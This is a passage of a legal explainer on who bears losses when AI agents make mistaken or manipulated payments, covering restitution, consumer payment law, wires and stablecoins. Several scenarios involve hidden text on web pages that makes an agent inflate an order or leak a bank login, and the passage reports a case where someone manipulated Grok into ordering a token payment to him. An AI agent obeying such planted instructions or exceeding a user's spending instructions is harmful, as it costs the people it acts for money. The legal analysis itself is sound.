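- Revlon could have bought back much of the debt for far less than its face value
- four days earlier, Revlon had made an offer to other creditors so that it would not have to repay this loan early

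One phone call to Citibank would have revealed the mistake. The firms may have honestly and even reasonably believed that the payment was real, but that belief was not enough to decide the case. The court considered whether a careful person with the same information, who stood to lose money by being wrong, would have called.

This test should apply fairly easily to recipients that use software. Six of the ten firms didn't know about the extra money until Citibank told them, and the court treated them the same as those that had noticed it. A company whose accounting program records a strange payment without alerting anyone should be treated no better.

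The second reason for the decision was that Revlon did not yet have to repay the loan. In the leading New York case, *Banque Worms* (1991), the lender had already demanded repayment of nearly $2 million that was due. The borrower's bank paid by mistake after the borrower had cancelled its instruction, and the lender kept the money. An English court might have decided that case differently. In *Barclays Bank v Simms* (1979), a bank recovered money it had paid on a check its customer had stopped, because the unauthorized payment did not discharge the customer's debt.

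Suppose an agent pays a landlord $4,000 in rent on the due date, although its user had told it to withhold the money during a dispute over a leak. The landlord can probably keep the rent, because the user owed it. If the agent also pays the next 11 months, the user has a good claim to get that $44,000 back, particularly if she has never paid early.

Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the decision, added separately, writing only for himself, that he doubted discharge for value applies to a purely accidental payment, because Citibank never intended to pay off anyone's debt. An agent that puts a number in the wrong field makes much the same error. The mistake is harder to classify when an agent misreads its instructions, selects a bill and pays it in full. The user did not intend to pay that bill, but a court that treats the agent's acts as hers might find that she did.

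### What an innocent recipient can keep

A recipient may spend money paid by mistake before anyone asks for it back. If the recipient had no notice of the mistake, Section 65 reduces what it owes to the extent that its actions after receiving the money would make full repayment unfair. Suppose the supplier sees the second $5,000, thinks it has had a good month and gives its staff a $2,000 bonus that it would not otherwise have paid. It will probably have to return only $3,000. If it spent the money on its usual rent instead, it would still owe all $5,000.

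The seller may also spend money automatically. When the trader's order for 1,000 cartridges arrives, the seller's software might immediately order 1,000 more from the manufacturer on terms that don't allow cancellation. The seller has then changed its position even though nobody there made a choice, and a court should take any resulting loss into account.

England adopted a similar defense in *Lipkin Gorman* (1991), where Lord Goff focused on whether repayment would be inequitable. One Essex Court's *Restitution Change of position* points out that a later judge, James Munby, read this as a broad question of fairness. On that reading, a recipient can argue from a wider range of circumstances, but the result is harder to predict.

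A creditor has a stronger defense under section 67. If it accepts money in payment of a valid debt without notice of a problem, it does not have to show that it spent anything or would be worse off if it gave the money back. Before the creditor learns of the mistake, the payment must be final and the creditor must know what it appears to be for.

This defense can protect someone who never dealt with the original payer. In December 2013 the telecoms company Ericsson overpaid Stutler, a sales firm, by $122,801.97. The next day Stutler's bank, CoreFirst, took $191,623.49 from the firm's account to pay down its loans and credit cards. The bank did not hear about the overpayment until March. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas held in *Ericsson Inc v. Corefirst Bank & Trust* (2017) that the bank could keep the money, whether or not Stutler had approved the withdrawal. Ericsson already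 had a judgment against Stutler, but could collect only as much as Stutler was able to pay.

Kansas had not adopted section 67, but the judge predicted that it would. A minority of states still require the creditor to show that it changed its position, especially when the creditor would otherwise get a large windfall.

Section 66 gives similar protection to someone who buys property, such as cartridges, without notice of an earlier owner's claim. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1969) called this a "perfect defense" in a dispute over land whose buyer learned of the rival claim a year after the purchase. Key argues in *Bona Fide Purchase as a Defence in the Law of Restitution* that this defense should be kept separate from change of position, because it defeats a claim to the property completely instead of reducing it. Someone who innocently pays $30 for a cartridge worth $45 can keep it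 without proving that returning it would cost him money.

### Waiting too long

The trader can also lose the right to rescind through her own behavior. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, writes that a person must choose promptly whether to rescind after discovering a mistake. He reasons that if even a victim of fraud has to act quickly, someone who merely made a mistake certainly does. Hall Ellis' *Rescission of Contract* lists affirmation, which means choosing to keep the contract after learning of the problem, among the English bars to rescission. It also lists resale to a good-faith purchaser and cases where the parties cannot substantially undo the deal.

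Selling some of the cartridges after discovering the error would probably be affirmation, just as it can be ratification. If the trader does nothing for four months while she watches the price, a court can refuse rescission under section 54 because she was speculating at the seller's expense. Delay before she knows about the error counts less against her. But if the manufacturer discontinues the printer in the meantime and the cartridges become almost worthless, rescission may be too unfair to the seller even if the trader's delay was innocent.

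In England, even a buyer who acts promptly may be unable to rescind for a non-fraudulent misrepresentation. Under section 2(2) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a court can keep the contract in force and award damages instead.

An AI agent makes it harder to say when the user found out about a mistake. Suppose the trader's agent writes "quantity may be wrong" in its log on Monday, continues to use the cartridges in her print shop and tells her on Friday. The law generally treats a person as knowing what her human representative learned while doing the job, and the seller could ask a court to apply the same rule to an AI agent. That would be a poor basis for affirmation, which is supposed to be a choice between keeping a contract and ending it, because the trader did not know she had a choice to make. But the seller has lost five days, and the trader will have to pay for whatever the agent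 used.

### A resale at four minutes past two

Suppose the trader is stuck with the order and tells her agent to sell the 900 cartridges she doesn't need for $30 each. At 2:00 a.m. it sells them all to a dealer's agent for $3 each, or $2,700. The cartridges are in a warehouse that keeps an electronic record of who owns them, so nobody has to move a box to complete a sale. At 2:04 the dealer's agent resells them to a wholesaler for $28 each, or $25,200. By 2:10 it has used that money to pay an overdue bank loan. By 2:30 the wholesaler's agent has sold 400 of the cartridges to a dozen shops, and the trader doesn't wake up until 7:00.

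She has a good case against the dealer, which should have suspected a missing zero. But the wholesaler paid a plausible price, so if the sale to the dealer was only voidable, the wholesaler and the shops can keep the cartridges. The bank can probably keep the $25,200 for the same reason that CoreFirst could keep Ericsson's money. The trader is left with a claim against the dealer for the value of the cartridges, less the $2,700 she received. At $28 per cartridge, the claim is worth $22,500, but the dealer has overdue loans and may not be able to pay.

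None of these rules is new, and people could have made the same trades over several weeks. But then the trader would probably have seen the $2,700 arrive and complained before the dealer found a buyer. Here she acted as soon as she knew, but the dealer had already found one.

English law might treat her better. If the dealer actually knew that $3 was a mistake, the first sale was void, so she could generally claim the cartridges even from the dozen innocent shops, though that would shift her loss onto them. But she would have to prove that the dealer knew, which is difficult if the dealer was asleep too.

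Automation may sometimes help her show that a later buyer was not innocent. If the warehouse's records were open to buyers, the wholesaler's agent could have seen in less than a second that the same cartridges had sold for $3 four minutes earlier. The wholesaler ought then to ask about the first sale. A wholesaler whose agent never looked could lose for the same reason as the Revlon lenders, who had not called Citibank.

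## Which rights return money without proof of a legal mistake?

Rescission can take months if the seller resists, because the buyer has to prove that something was wrong with the contract. A buyer may be able to get her money back faster by cancelling within a fixed period or by having her bank or card company reverse the payment. But these rights often last only days or weeks, and many protect only consumers.

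That leaves out the sole trader, who buys for her business. Suppose a parent wants two cartridges for a home printer and her AI agent orders 20, so she pays $1,000 instead of $100. The agent has made the same tenfold error, but the parent has rights that the trader lacks.

### Fourteen days to cancel in Europe

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who buys goods online can cancel within 14 days of receiving them, without giving a reason. If the parent lives in the EU, she can cancel whether she mistyped the number, her agent malfunctioned or a stranger planted hidden text. The seller must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery within 14 days of learning of the cancellation, but it can wait until she returns the cartridges or proves that she has sent them. She usually pays for the return.

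She can examine the goods as she would in a shop. If she goes further and uses some, she must pay for the lost value, but she can still cancel, unlike a buyer who relies on UETA's error rule. If the seller never tells her she can cancel, she has up to 12 more months. A notice that only her agent saw might not count, but a confirmation e-mail addressed to her probably would.

Since June 19, 2026, online sellers have also had to provide a clearly labeled way to cancel on their websites throughout the 14 days, such as a button marked "withdraw from contract here". An agent provider could have its agent compare each purchase with the user's instruction and use the button to cancel any that don't match.

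The exceptions to the right to cancel cover much of what people ask agents to arrange. A consumer has no right to cancel a flight, a hotel room for particular dates, a concert ticket, fresh food or anything made to her specifications. She also loses the right to cancel a download once it starts, if she expressly agreed to it starting and acknowledged that she would lose the right. It is unsettled whether her agent can agree for her by ticking a box. The seller would argue that the agent is her tool, so its agreement counts as hers. But the requirement exists to make a person stop and think, which doesn't happen when the agent ticks the box for her.

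The United States has no general equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel some sales made at their homes or at temporary locations, but it doesn't cover online purchases. Another FTC rule lets online buyers cancel if the seller cannot ship on time. Airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours or let customers cancel a direct booking within that time, if the flight is at least a week away. An American whose agent orders too many cartridges depends mostly on the store's return policy.

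### When a debit payment is unauthorized

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers who pay by debit card or directly from a bank account. They do not cover business accounts. A consumer can recover most or all of an unauthorized transfer. A transfer is unauthorized if someone else makes it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it.

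The parent's agent had no authority to buy 20 cartridges, so she might expect to qualify. But the definition, which America's Credit Unions' *Unauthorized Transactions and Error Resolution Procedures* quotes, has an important exclusion. A transfer is not unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it the "access device" to her account, unless she had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorized. Access devices include debit cards, PINs and other means of making transfers, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation E.)

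Under an official comment in *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, a consumer who lets a relative or co-worker make transfers is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority she gave. A parent who gives an AI agent her debit card and tells it to buy two cartridges is in much the same position as one who gives the card to her nephew.

The transfer is authorized whether the program was only her tool or its provider made the transfer. In the first case she made the transfer herself, and in the second she gave the provider access. So it doesn't help her much to object that the exclusion refers to a "person" and a program is not a person.

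She would have a better argument if her bank had issued the agent a payment credential with a $100 limit and then let a $1,000 payment through. Regulation E also requires banks to correct errors, and Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* lists an incorrect transfer as one kind of error. A payment that the bank allowed over its own limit is arguably an incorrect transfer.

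The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) likewise concludes that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. The association has an interest in this conclusion because it represents the banks that would otherwise have to give refunds, but the wording of the regulation supports the conclusion.

Fraud can change the result. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes the parent's agent send her bank login to a thief, who empties her account. The bank might argue that she gave the thief access because her agent sent the login. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) notes that the text of Regulation E leaves room for this argument, but the official interpretation rejects it. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a consumer who is tricked into sharing her account information has not furnished an access device. The guidance was written for human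 victims, but the thief obtained the login by fraud whether he deceived her or her software.

This rule is harder to apply to prompt injection that only changes a quantity. In version 5 of the cartridge order, a stranger planted the text, but the buyer had given the agent access, and the payment it made went to an honest seller. In version 4, the dishonest seller itself charged the card, so a consumer could argue that the seller had obtained her card number by fraud. She would also have to show that she got no benefit, which would be difficult because she received 20 working cartridges.

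How much a consumer can lose to an unauthorized transfer depends on how quickly she reports it. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits:

- If she loses a card or other access device, or someone steals it, and she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, she owes at most $50.
- If she takes longer, she can owe up to $500.
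- If she still has not reported the problem 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing an unauthorized transfer, there is no limit on what she can owe for later transfers that a report would have prevented.

If no lost or stolen access device was involved, she owes nothing for transfers up to the end of the 60 days. The bank generally has to finish investigating within 10 business days or provisionally return the money while it continues.

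A consumer whose agent has gone wrong should therefore tell her bank that the agent is no longer authorized, as well as deleting the app. Any payments the agent makes after she tells the bank can count as unauthorized.

### Banks that will not cover outside agents

In the fall of 2026 several large American banks tried to keep outside AI agents away from their customers' accounts. Citi does not let them log in or make transactions, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bank of America is limiting their access while it works out who is liable for the payments they make, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block them too. Banks also have a commercial reason to worry. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

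The banks then changed their terms. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) summarizes a TechCrunch report that Citi, PNC and Citizens had joined JPMorgan and Bank of America in making customers responsible for what outside agents do. The banks say they will not reverse an agent's transactions, even mistaken ones. Under Citi's terms, customers are responsible even if hackers take over the agent, but they do not take on this extra liability when they use Citi's own agents.

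For an agent's mistakes, these terms add little to Regulation E, which already leaves most of the loss with the consumer. The term on hacking goes further and may not be enforceable. Benton explains that a bank cannot increase a consumer's liability for unauthorized transfers by agreement, or because she was careless. The consumer seems to have the better argument because she never gave the hacker access, though Citi could argue that she gave the agent access and the hacker got in through it. A business customer cannot rely on Regulation E, so the term may bind the sole trader.

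PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on December 8 that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly making customers bear losses caused by AI agents. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

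Federal regulators have done less. In January the Consumer Bankers Association wrote that regulators had issued no specific guidance on agent payments and had given no sign that they soon would. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that in June Representative Bill Foster of Illinois asked whether the law was ready for agents' payments that go wrong. Financial services attorneys expect lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

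### Credit cards and the $50 cap

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, which implements it, limit a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. The cap also covers business cards, so the sole trader can use it. But a charge counts as unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit.

An Alabama court applied the rule to a similar overspend in *Martin v. American Express* (1978). Robert Martin lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. Martin said he had also asked American Express in writing to keep the account's total below $1,000. The associate ran up about $5,300. The court held Martin liable because he had handed over the card voluntarily, and it made no difference that the associate had ignored the limit.

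If other courts follow *Martin*, the trader in version 3 owes the full $50,000. State law determines who has authority, so a court in another state could decide differently. The trader would have a better case than Martin if the card company had received, with the charge, a digital record of her $5,000 limit that its computers could check automatically. In version 4 she can add that the dishonest seller never believed the agent had authority. It is unclear whether that would be enough against the card company, which knew nothing about the hidden text.

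A consumer can also dispute a billing error by writing to the card company within 60 days of the first statement that shows it. The company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter, and she can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. Billing errors include charges for goods that the buyer did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the parent's agent orders 20 cartridges and 20 arrive, the seller has delivered what the agent ordered. The rule would help her more if the agent had ordered two and the seller had sent 20.

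Finally, a consumer can often raise against the card company the same defenses she has against the seller. If hidden text tricked her agent, for example, she can refuse to pay the card company on the ground that the seller's misrepresentation entitles her to rescind. She must first try to resolve the problem with the seller, and the purchase must normally cost more than $50 and take place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. The distance rule is hard to apply online because it is not obvious where an online purchase takes place. The right covers only what she still owes on the purchase, so paying off the card can end it. She still needs a legal ground for refusing to pay, but she can wait for the card company to sue instead of suing the seller herself.

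### Chargebacks and new promises for agent purchases

Card networks have their own rules for returning money through chargebacks. The cardholder complains to her bank, which takes the payment back from the merchant's bank. The merchant can contest this with evidence, such as a delivery receipt. The usual deadline for a chargeback is about 120 days, though the starting date depends on the complaint.

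Standard grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived and goods that do not match their description, but not an agent buying the wrong thing. In version 3, the seller will probably win because it can produce an order for 1,000 cartridges and proof that it delivered them.

A buyer may have a better chance of a chargeback if she returns the goods and the store refuses a refund. Networks can allow one if the store never properly disclosed its limits on returns. If her agent loaded the page that said "all sales final" but she never saw it, she can argue that the store never told her. No network appears to have settled whether telling the agent is enough.

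Card companies have a reason to offer more, because only 23% of American consumers trust generative AI to handle payments, according to a Visa survey that KSL cites. American Express has gone furthest, announcing in April 2026 that it would protect cardholders from mistaken purchases by AI agents registered with the company. In November, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express as the only credit card provider with such protection. But the company's own *The next generation of commerce* promises the benefit only "in the future", with full terms to follow.

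Under the terms published so far, the agent must send American Express a record of the cardholder's confirmed request. A purchase that departs from this record can count as an agent error. The cardholder must first try to return the goods, if possible. American Express may then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused, but it can reject claims based on instructions it cannot verify, such as a request for the "best" product.

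In the cartridge order, this would protect the trader in version 3, because the instruction she confirmed was for 100. It would not help in version 2, where she mistyped the instruction and the agent followed it. Versions 4 and 5 would probably also qualify, because the published terms have no exclusion for hidden text.

The seller can also send American Express the contents of the shopping cart. An executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that this was optional and could "smooth out any disputes or chargebacks". With both records, American Express could see in seconds that the cardholder had asked for 100 cartridges and the agent had put 1,000 in the cart. Ideally, it would compare the two records before approving the charge.

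Other networks have been slower to promise refunds. Visa and Mastercard have released products for managing the risks of AI agents and are working with Ant International on a shared way to identify the agents, according to Adams's *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (2026). EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework for agent purchases and asked for comments by September 30. The draft is "by no means a final set of rules", according to Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026).

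The trading app Robinhood takes the opposite approach from American Express. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Robinhood users assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". The app does keep the agent's money in a separate account, with spending limits and a button to shut the agent off.

An agent may also choose how to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees could use new payment systems, including some based on cryptocurrency, that lack the card networks' protections. A user who saves a few dollars this way may not realize that she has given up her right to a chargeback.

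### Bank wires

A business might pay a $50,000 bill by bank wire instead. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most American wires that Regulation E does not cover, and it makes them hard to reverse.

The trader can cancel a wire if she notifies her bank early enough for it to act before it accepts the instruction, which usually means before it sends the money on. After that, she needs the bank's agreement, unless the rules of the payment system allow cancellation without it. Once the seller's bank has accepted the payment, agreement is enough only if the payment was unauthorized or the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid someone who was not entitled to the money, or paid more than the recipient was entitled to.

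If the trader's agent wired $50,000 to pay a $5,000 invoice, that would be the third kind of mistake. In version 3, however, the agent ordered 1,000 cartridges and paid for 1,000. If the order binds the trader, she has no ground for cancelling it, and the seller was entitled to all $50,000.

She has more protection if she and her bank have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. Suppose the bank promises to telephone her before it sends any payment over $6,000. Her agent tries to pay $50,000 instead of the $5,000 she intended, and the bank forgets to call. If she followed the procedure and the call would have caught the error, Article 4A makes her responsible for only $5,000. The bank is left to claim the other $45,000 from the recipient under the law of mistake and restitution. This rule resembles the part of UETA's error rule that depends on an agreed security procedure, and it is the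 most useful rule in Article 4A for someone who lets an agent send wires.

Letting the bank argue that the agent intended to pay $50,000, and that its intention counts as the trader's, would defeat the purpose of a procedure that both sides adopted because the agent might get a number wrong. The trader should still check her account notices promptly, because she may have to cover the bank's losses if she doesn't report an error within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed 90 days.

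Without such a procedure, she is unlikely to persuade her bank that the wire was unauthorized. If the bank used commercially reasonable security checks in good faith, it can generally treat a payment that passes them as hers. An exception covers some outsiders who break in, but not someone she gave the means of making payments.

These rules may change. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced a joint committee with the American Law Institute on fraudulent checks and wire transfers. The committee is on a fast track and can draft amendments to Article 4A. Because its subject is fraud, it could address agents that follow a thief's hidden instructions. An agent that adds a zero to a payment by its own error appears to fall outside its task.

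### Britain's rule for deceived payers

American banks can often refuse to refund a payment that a fraudster tricked a customer into sending, because the customer authorized it. The United Kingdom gives these victims more help. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims who paid by bank transfer within the country. When the rule began, it capped reimbursement at £85,000 per claim and let firms deduct up to £100. Victims have 13 months to claim. The firm that sent the money and the one that received it split the cost, which gives both a reason to look for fraud.

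The rule protects very small businesses as well as consumers, so a British sole trader could use it. But she could lose her claim if she was grossly negligent, and a bank might argue that letting a poorly protected agent spend £40,000 is gross negligence. That argument seems harsh on someone who used a popular product in the normal way.

It is also unclear whether the rule applies when only the agent was deceived. If hidden text made an agent pay a false invoice into a thief's account, reimbursement would fit the rule's purpose. The cartridge order is a weaker case because the trader meant to pay this seller for cartridges and received genuine ones. Her bank would probably call the matter a commercial dispute, which the rule does not cover. In version 4 she could reply that the seller's hidden text was itself the fraud, but she could not argue this in version 5, because the seller was honest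 and the stranger received nothing.

### The cartridge order by each route

The second column of the table shows whether the sole trader could use each route. The numbered columns show the likely result in each version for a buyer who qualifies, if the seller refuses a refund. "Unsettled" means both sides have a serious argument and there is no clear ruling.

| Route | Open to the sole trader? | 1: she mistypes on the site | 2: she mistypes to her agent | 3: agent adds a zero | 4: seller's hidden text | 5: stranger's hidden text |
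|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU 14-day cancellation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debit payment, Regulation E | No | No | No | Probably not | Unsettled | Probably not |
| Credit card, $50 cap | Yes | No | No | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Credit card, defenses against the seller | No | With a legal ground | With a legal ground | With a legal ground | Yes, on any unpaid balance | With a legal ground |
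| Ordinary chargeback | Usually | No | No | Probably not | Unsettled | Probably not |
| American Express's promised protection | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Wire, before the bank accepts it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wire, after the seller's bank accepts it | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Unsettled | Rarely |
| UK reimbursement, bank transfer | Yes | No | No | No | Unsettled | Probably not |

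Only the two rights that depend solely on timing work in every version. Most of the others depend on whether the buyer authorized the payment, and a buyer who lets an agent spend her money has usually authorized it.

### Should sellers pay for other people's agents?

Merchants have good reason to resist a general right to reverse agents' purchases. The seller in version 3 filled the order correctly and could not see the buyer's instruction. If the buyer's card company takes back the $50,000, the seller has to recover 1,000 cartridges from a buyer who may be slow to return them. The seller may also have to pay a chargeback fee, and card networks can penalize merchants with too many disputes. Some buyers will also lie. A buyer who finds the same cartridges for $40 each the next day could blame her agent for a purchase she had wanted.

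A well-designed right would meet much of this objection. It could require the buyer to report the error promptly and return the goods unused, as UETA's error rule does. It could also require that her instruction be recorded before the purchase, as American Express plans to do, so that she could not invent an error afterward. European stores have for years accepted returns without requiring a reason and have built the cost into their prices.

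The refund also doesn't have to come from the merchant. A card company could refund the buyer itself, then seek the money from the agent's provider or treat it as a cost of attracting customers. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that card networks fund their current protections through the fees they charge merchants, so merchants might still pay in the end. But a merchant can plan for a small fee on every sale more easily than for the sudden loss of $50,000.

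Sellers of fresh food and concert tickets have a better objection, because what they get back may be worthless by the time the buyer notices the mistake. The EU already excludes both from its right to cancel, and a refund rule for agents' errors would probably need similar exceptions or someone other than the seller to pay.

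## What can be recovered when the payment was made in cryptocurrency?

Card payments, bank transfers and wires go through companies that can sometimes send the money back. Suppose instead that the sole trader's agent pays the $50,000 for 1,000 cartridges in USDC, a stablecoin. Stablecoins are digital tokens pegged to an ordinary currency, and USDC's issuer promises to redeem each token for a dollar. The trader can still rescind if she has a legal ground, but there is no bank or card company between her and the seller.

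### Why nobody can reverse the transfer

A blockchain is a record of who holds which tokens. Many computers with different owners keep copies of it and follow the same rules for adding entries. To send a token, the holder signs an instruction with a private key, a secret code that works like a password nobody can reset. The network checks the signature, but it cannot check whether the holder intended to send that amount.

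Once the network has confirmed a transfer, no operator can undo it. Most of the network would have to agree to change the record. Ethereum's users did this in 2016 after an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO, but some objected and kept the old record going as a separate currency. Users won't do this to reverse a purchase of printer cartridges, so the trader gets her tokens back only if the seller signs a new transfer.

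Many agents that pay in stablecoins use x402, a protocol for buying things like data and computing time. The agent requests something from a website, the website replies with a price, and the agent signs a payment. A company called a facilitator then posts the payment to the blockchain and covers the network's fee. Unlike a card company, the facilitator only passes on what the agent signed and cannot take the money back from the seller.

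It is hard to tell how much agents spend this way. Coin Insider's *Crypto Rails Become AI Agents’ Payment Layer* reports the trading firm Keyrock's estimate of $73 million across 176 million transactions between May 2025 and April 2026, almost all in USDC. According to Stablecoin Insider, x402's website showed $24 million for the 30 days to August 25, 2026.

Much of this activity may not be real buying. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on the Base blockchain from September 2025 to June 2026. In 21% of them, the payer was paying itself or the money went around a closed loop. Another 64% moved between wallets that appeared to be linked. Because facilitators cover the fees, anyone can inflate the count for almost nothing. Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to services they could name,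 and estimated that at most $20.3 million was genuine.

The average payment was about 32 cents. Nobody will sue over a single payment that small, but an agent stuck in a loop could make 100,000 of them overnight and spend $32,000.

### A court order needs someone to obey it

Payment in cryptocurrency need not prevent recovery if the seller is an ordinary business. A court that sets the cartridge order aside can order the seller to repay $50,000 and, if the seller refuses, let the trader collect from the seller's bank account. Recovery is harder if the tokens have gone to a stranger, or if the seller in version 4, who planted hidden text to inflate the order, turns out to be a fake storefront.

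A claimant may still have strong rights in principle. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), hackers locked a Canadian insurance company's computers, and the company's own insurer paid a ransom of about $950,000 in bitcoin. Investigators traced most of the bitcoin to an account at the exchange Bitfinex. The English High Court treated bitcoin as property and ordered that nobody move the traced coins. When tokens count as property, the owner of particular tokens can claim them from whoever holds them, and comes ahead of the holder's ordinary creditors in a bankruptcy.

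A judge cannot sign a blockchain transfer without the private key. The court has to identify the person who has the key and order them to make the transfer, under threat of a fine or prison. If the tokens went to another agent's wallet, the claimant has to identify the person or firm behind that agent because, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out, courts cannot order software to pay damages.

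Exchanges are often the best place to look, because thieves usually need one to turn tokens into ordinary money, and most large exchanges check their customers' identities. In the United States, a claimant can often sue an unnamed "John Doe" and subpoena the exchange for that person's details. English courts can make similar disclosure orders, and since 2022 their rules have made it easier to seek information from exchanges abroad. An exchange with no staff or assets in a cooperative country may ignore the order.

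A claimant also needs to keep the defendant from moving the money during the case. English courts can freeze a defendant's assets worldwide if there is a real risk that he will hide them. Under *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), American federal courts generally cannot freeze assets before judgment for a claimant who seeks only damages, but they have more freedom to do so if she claims the particular assets as hers. The trader therefore has a reason to seek rescission and the return of the tokens instead of only damages.

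Even then she has to prove where the tokens went. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), a fraud victim sued Bitkub, a Thai exchange, alleging that it had received some of his stablecoins. The English judge accepted that the coins were property but dismissed the claim because the evidence did not show that his coins had reached Bitkub.

### What a stablecoin issuer can freeze

Unlike Bitcoin, USDC has an issuer, Circle, which can block a wallet so that the USDC inside cannot move. In 2022, after hackers took almost $8 million from the exchange LCX, a New York court had Circle freeze about $1.3 million in USDC. However, Particle.news' *Circle Weighs Off-Chain Refunds for USDC Transactions* notes that issuers can block tokens but cannot reverse a completed transfer.

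Some issuers have claimed wider powers. The terms of another stablecoin, Binance USD, let its issuer freeze tokens and remove them from a holder engaged in illicit activity. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 federal law due to take effect by January 2027, will require American issuers to be able to freeze, seize or destroy tokens under a lawful order.

The weak point of freezing funds is speed. Circle's chief executive says the company freezes USDC only when a court or law enforcement tells it to (Miller, 2026, *Circle's CEO Justifies USDC Freeze Policy Amid Rising Criticism*). A blockchain investigator known as ZachXBT counts more than 15 cases since 2022, involving over $420 million, in which he says Circle did too little about illicit USDC. Miller (2026) reports in *Circle's Compliance Challenges Put Its Reputation at Risk in the Stablecoin Market* that one of these cases was the April 2026 theft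 of about $286 million from Drift, a trading platform.

Circle's caution about freezing wallets is easier to defend in an ordinary dispute than after a huge theft. If Circle froze wallets whenever a buyer complained, the trader could cut off an honest seller's money by sending an e-mail. But the police are unlikely to take an interest in a $45,000 dispute, and by the time the trader has a court order, the tokens may have passed through a dozen wallets.

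### When an innocent person has the tokens

Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model text from 2022, makes it even harder to follow tokens from wallet to wallet. It covers "controllable electronic records", meaning digital assets that one person can use, keep from others and transfer. CryptoSlate's *UCC Article 12 Controllable Electronic Records Amendments* explains that a "qualifying purchaser" takes such an asset free of other people's property claims. To qualify, the purchaser must gain control of the asset for value, in good faith and without notice of any such claim. The rule applies only in states that have enacted it.

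This rule protects buyers more than the usual rule for goods, under which even an innocent buyer generally gets no title from a thief. It makes tokens more like cash. Whether the trader's contract was void or merely voidable could decide who owns a resold laptop, but it would matter much less for the USDC she paid, because a later holder who qualifies can keep the USDC either way.

The seller in version 5 may qualify too, because a stranger planted the hidden text and the seller gave cartridges in exchange for the tokens. The dishonest seller in version 4 cannot claim good faith. But Article 12 covers who owns the tokens, so it does not by itself determine whether a seller must refund the price after a court sets the contract aside.

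### Two agents that lost their tokens

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent all its memecoins, tokens that people trade mostly as a joke or a gamble, to a stranger on X. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, puts the error at 1,000 times the intended amount, worth about $250,000 at the time. The agent posted that it had meant to give him $4, as ForkLog reports. (Those figures don't fit together, since a thousandth of $250,000 is $250.)

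Nick Pash, the OpenAI employee who built the agent and gave it the wallet, would have a decent claim to get the tokens back. A person who gives away far more than he meant to can usually recover the excess, and Article 12 does not protect the recipient because he paid nothing. But Pash would have to find out who was behind the account. The recipient could also argue that he had already spent the money in good faith. The agent's post about how hard it had laughed might make it harder for Pash to persuade a court that he objected.

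Three months later, someone manipulated Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, into instructing Bankr, an automated trading service, to make a payment. Bankr sent that person 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok's X account. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values them at $150,000 to $174,000, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000. The recipient sold the tokens soon afterward.

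Bankr's founder said about 80% of the funds had been returned and the rest was in dispute. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, said the recipient offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If so, he returned the money because people knew who he was.

It is not obvious who could have sued him. Bankr said that it did not hold the wallet's keys, that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet. xAI is therefore probably the best claimant, but it might have little interest in suing over a wallet it never asked for.

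### Tokens and payments with a way back

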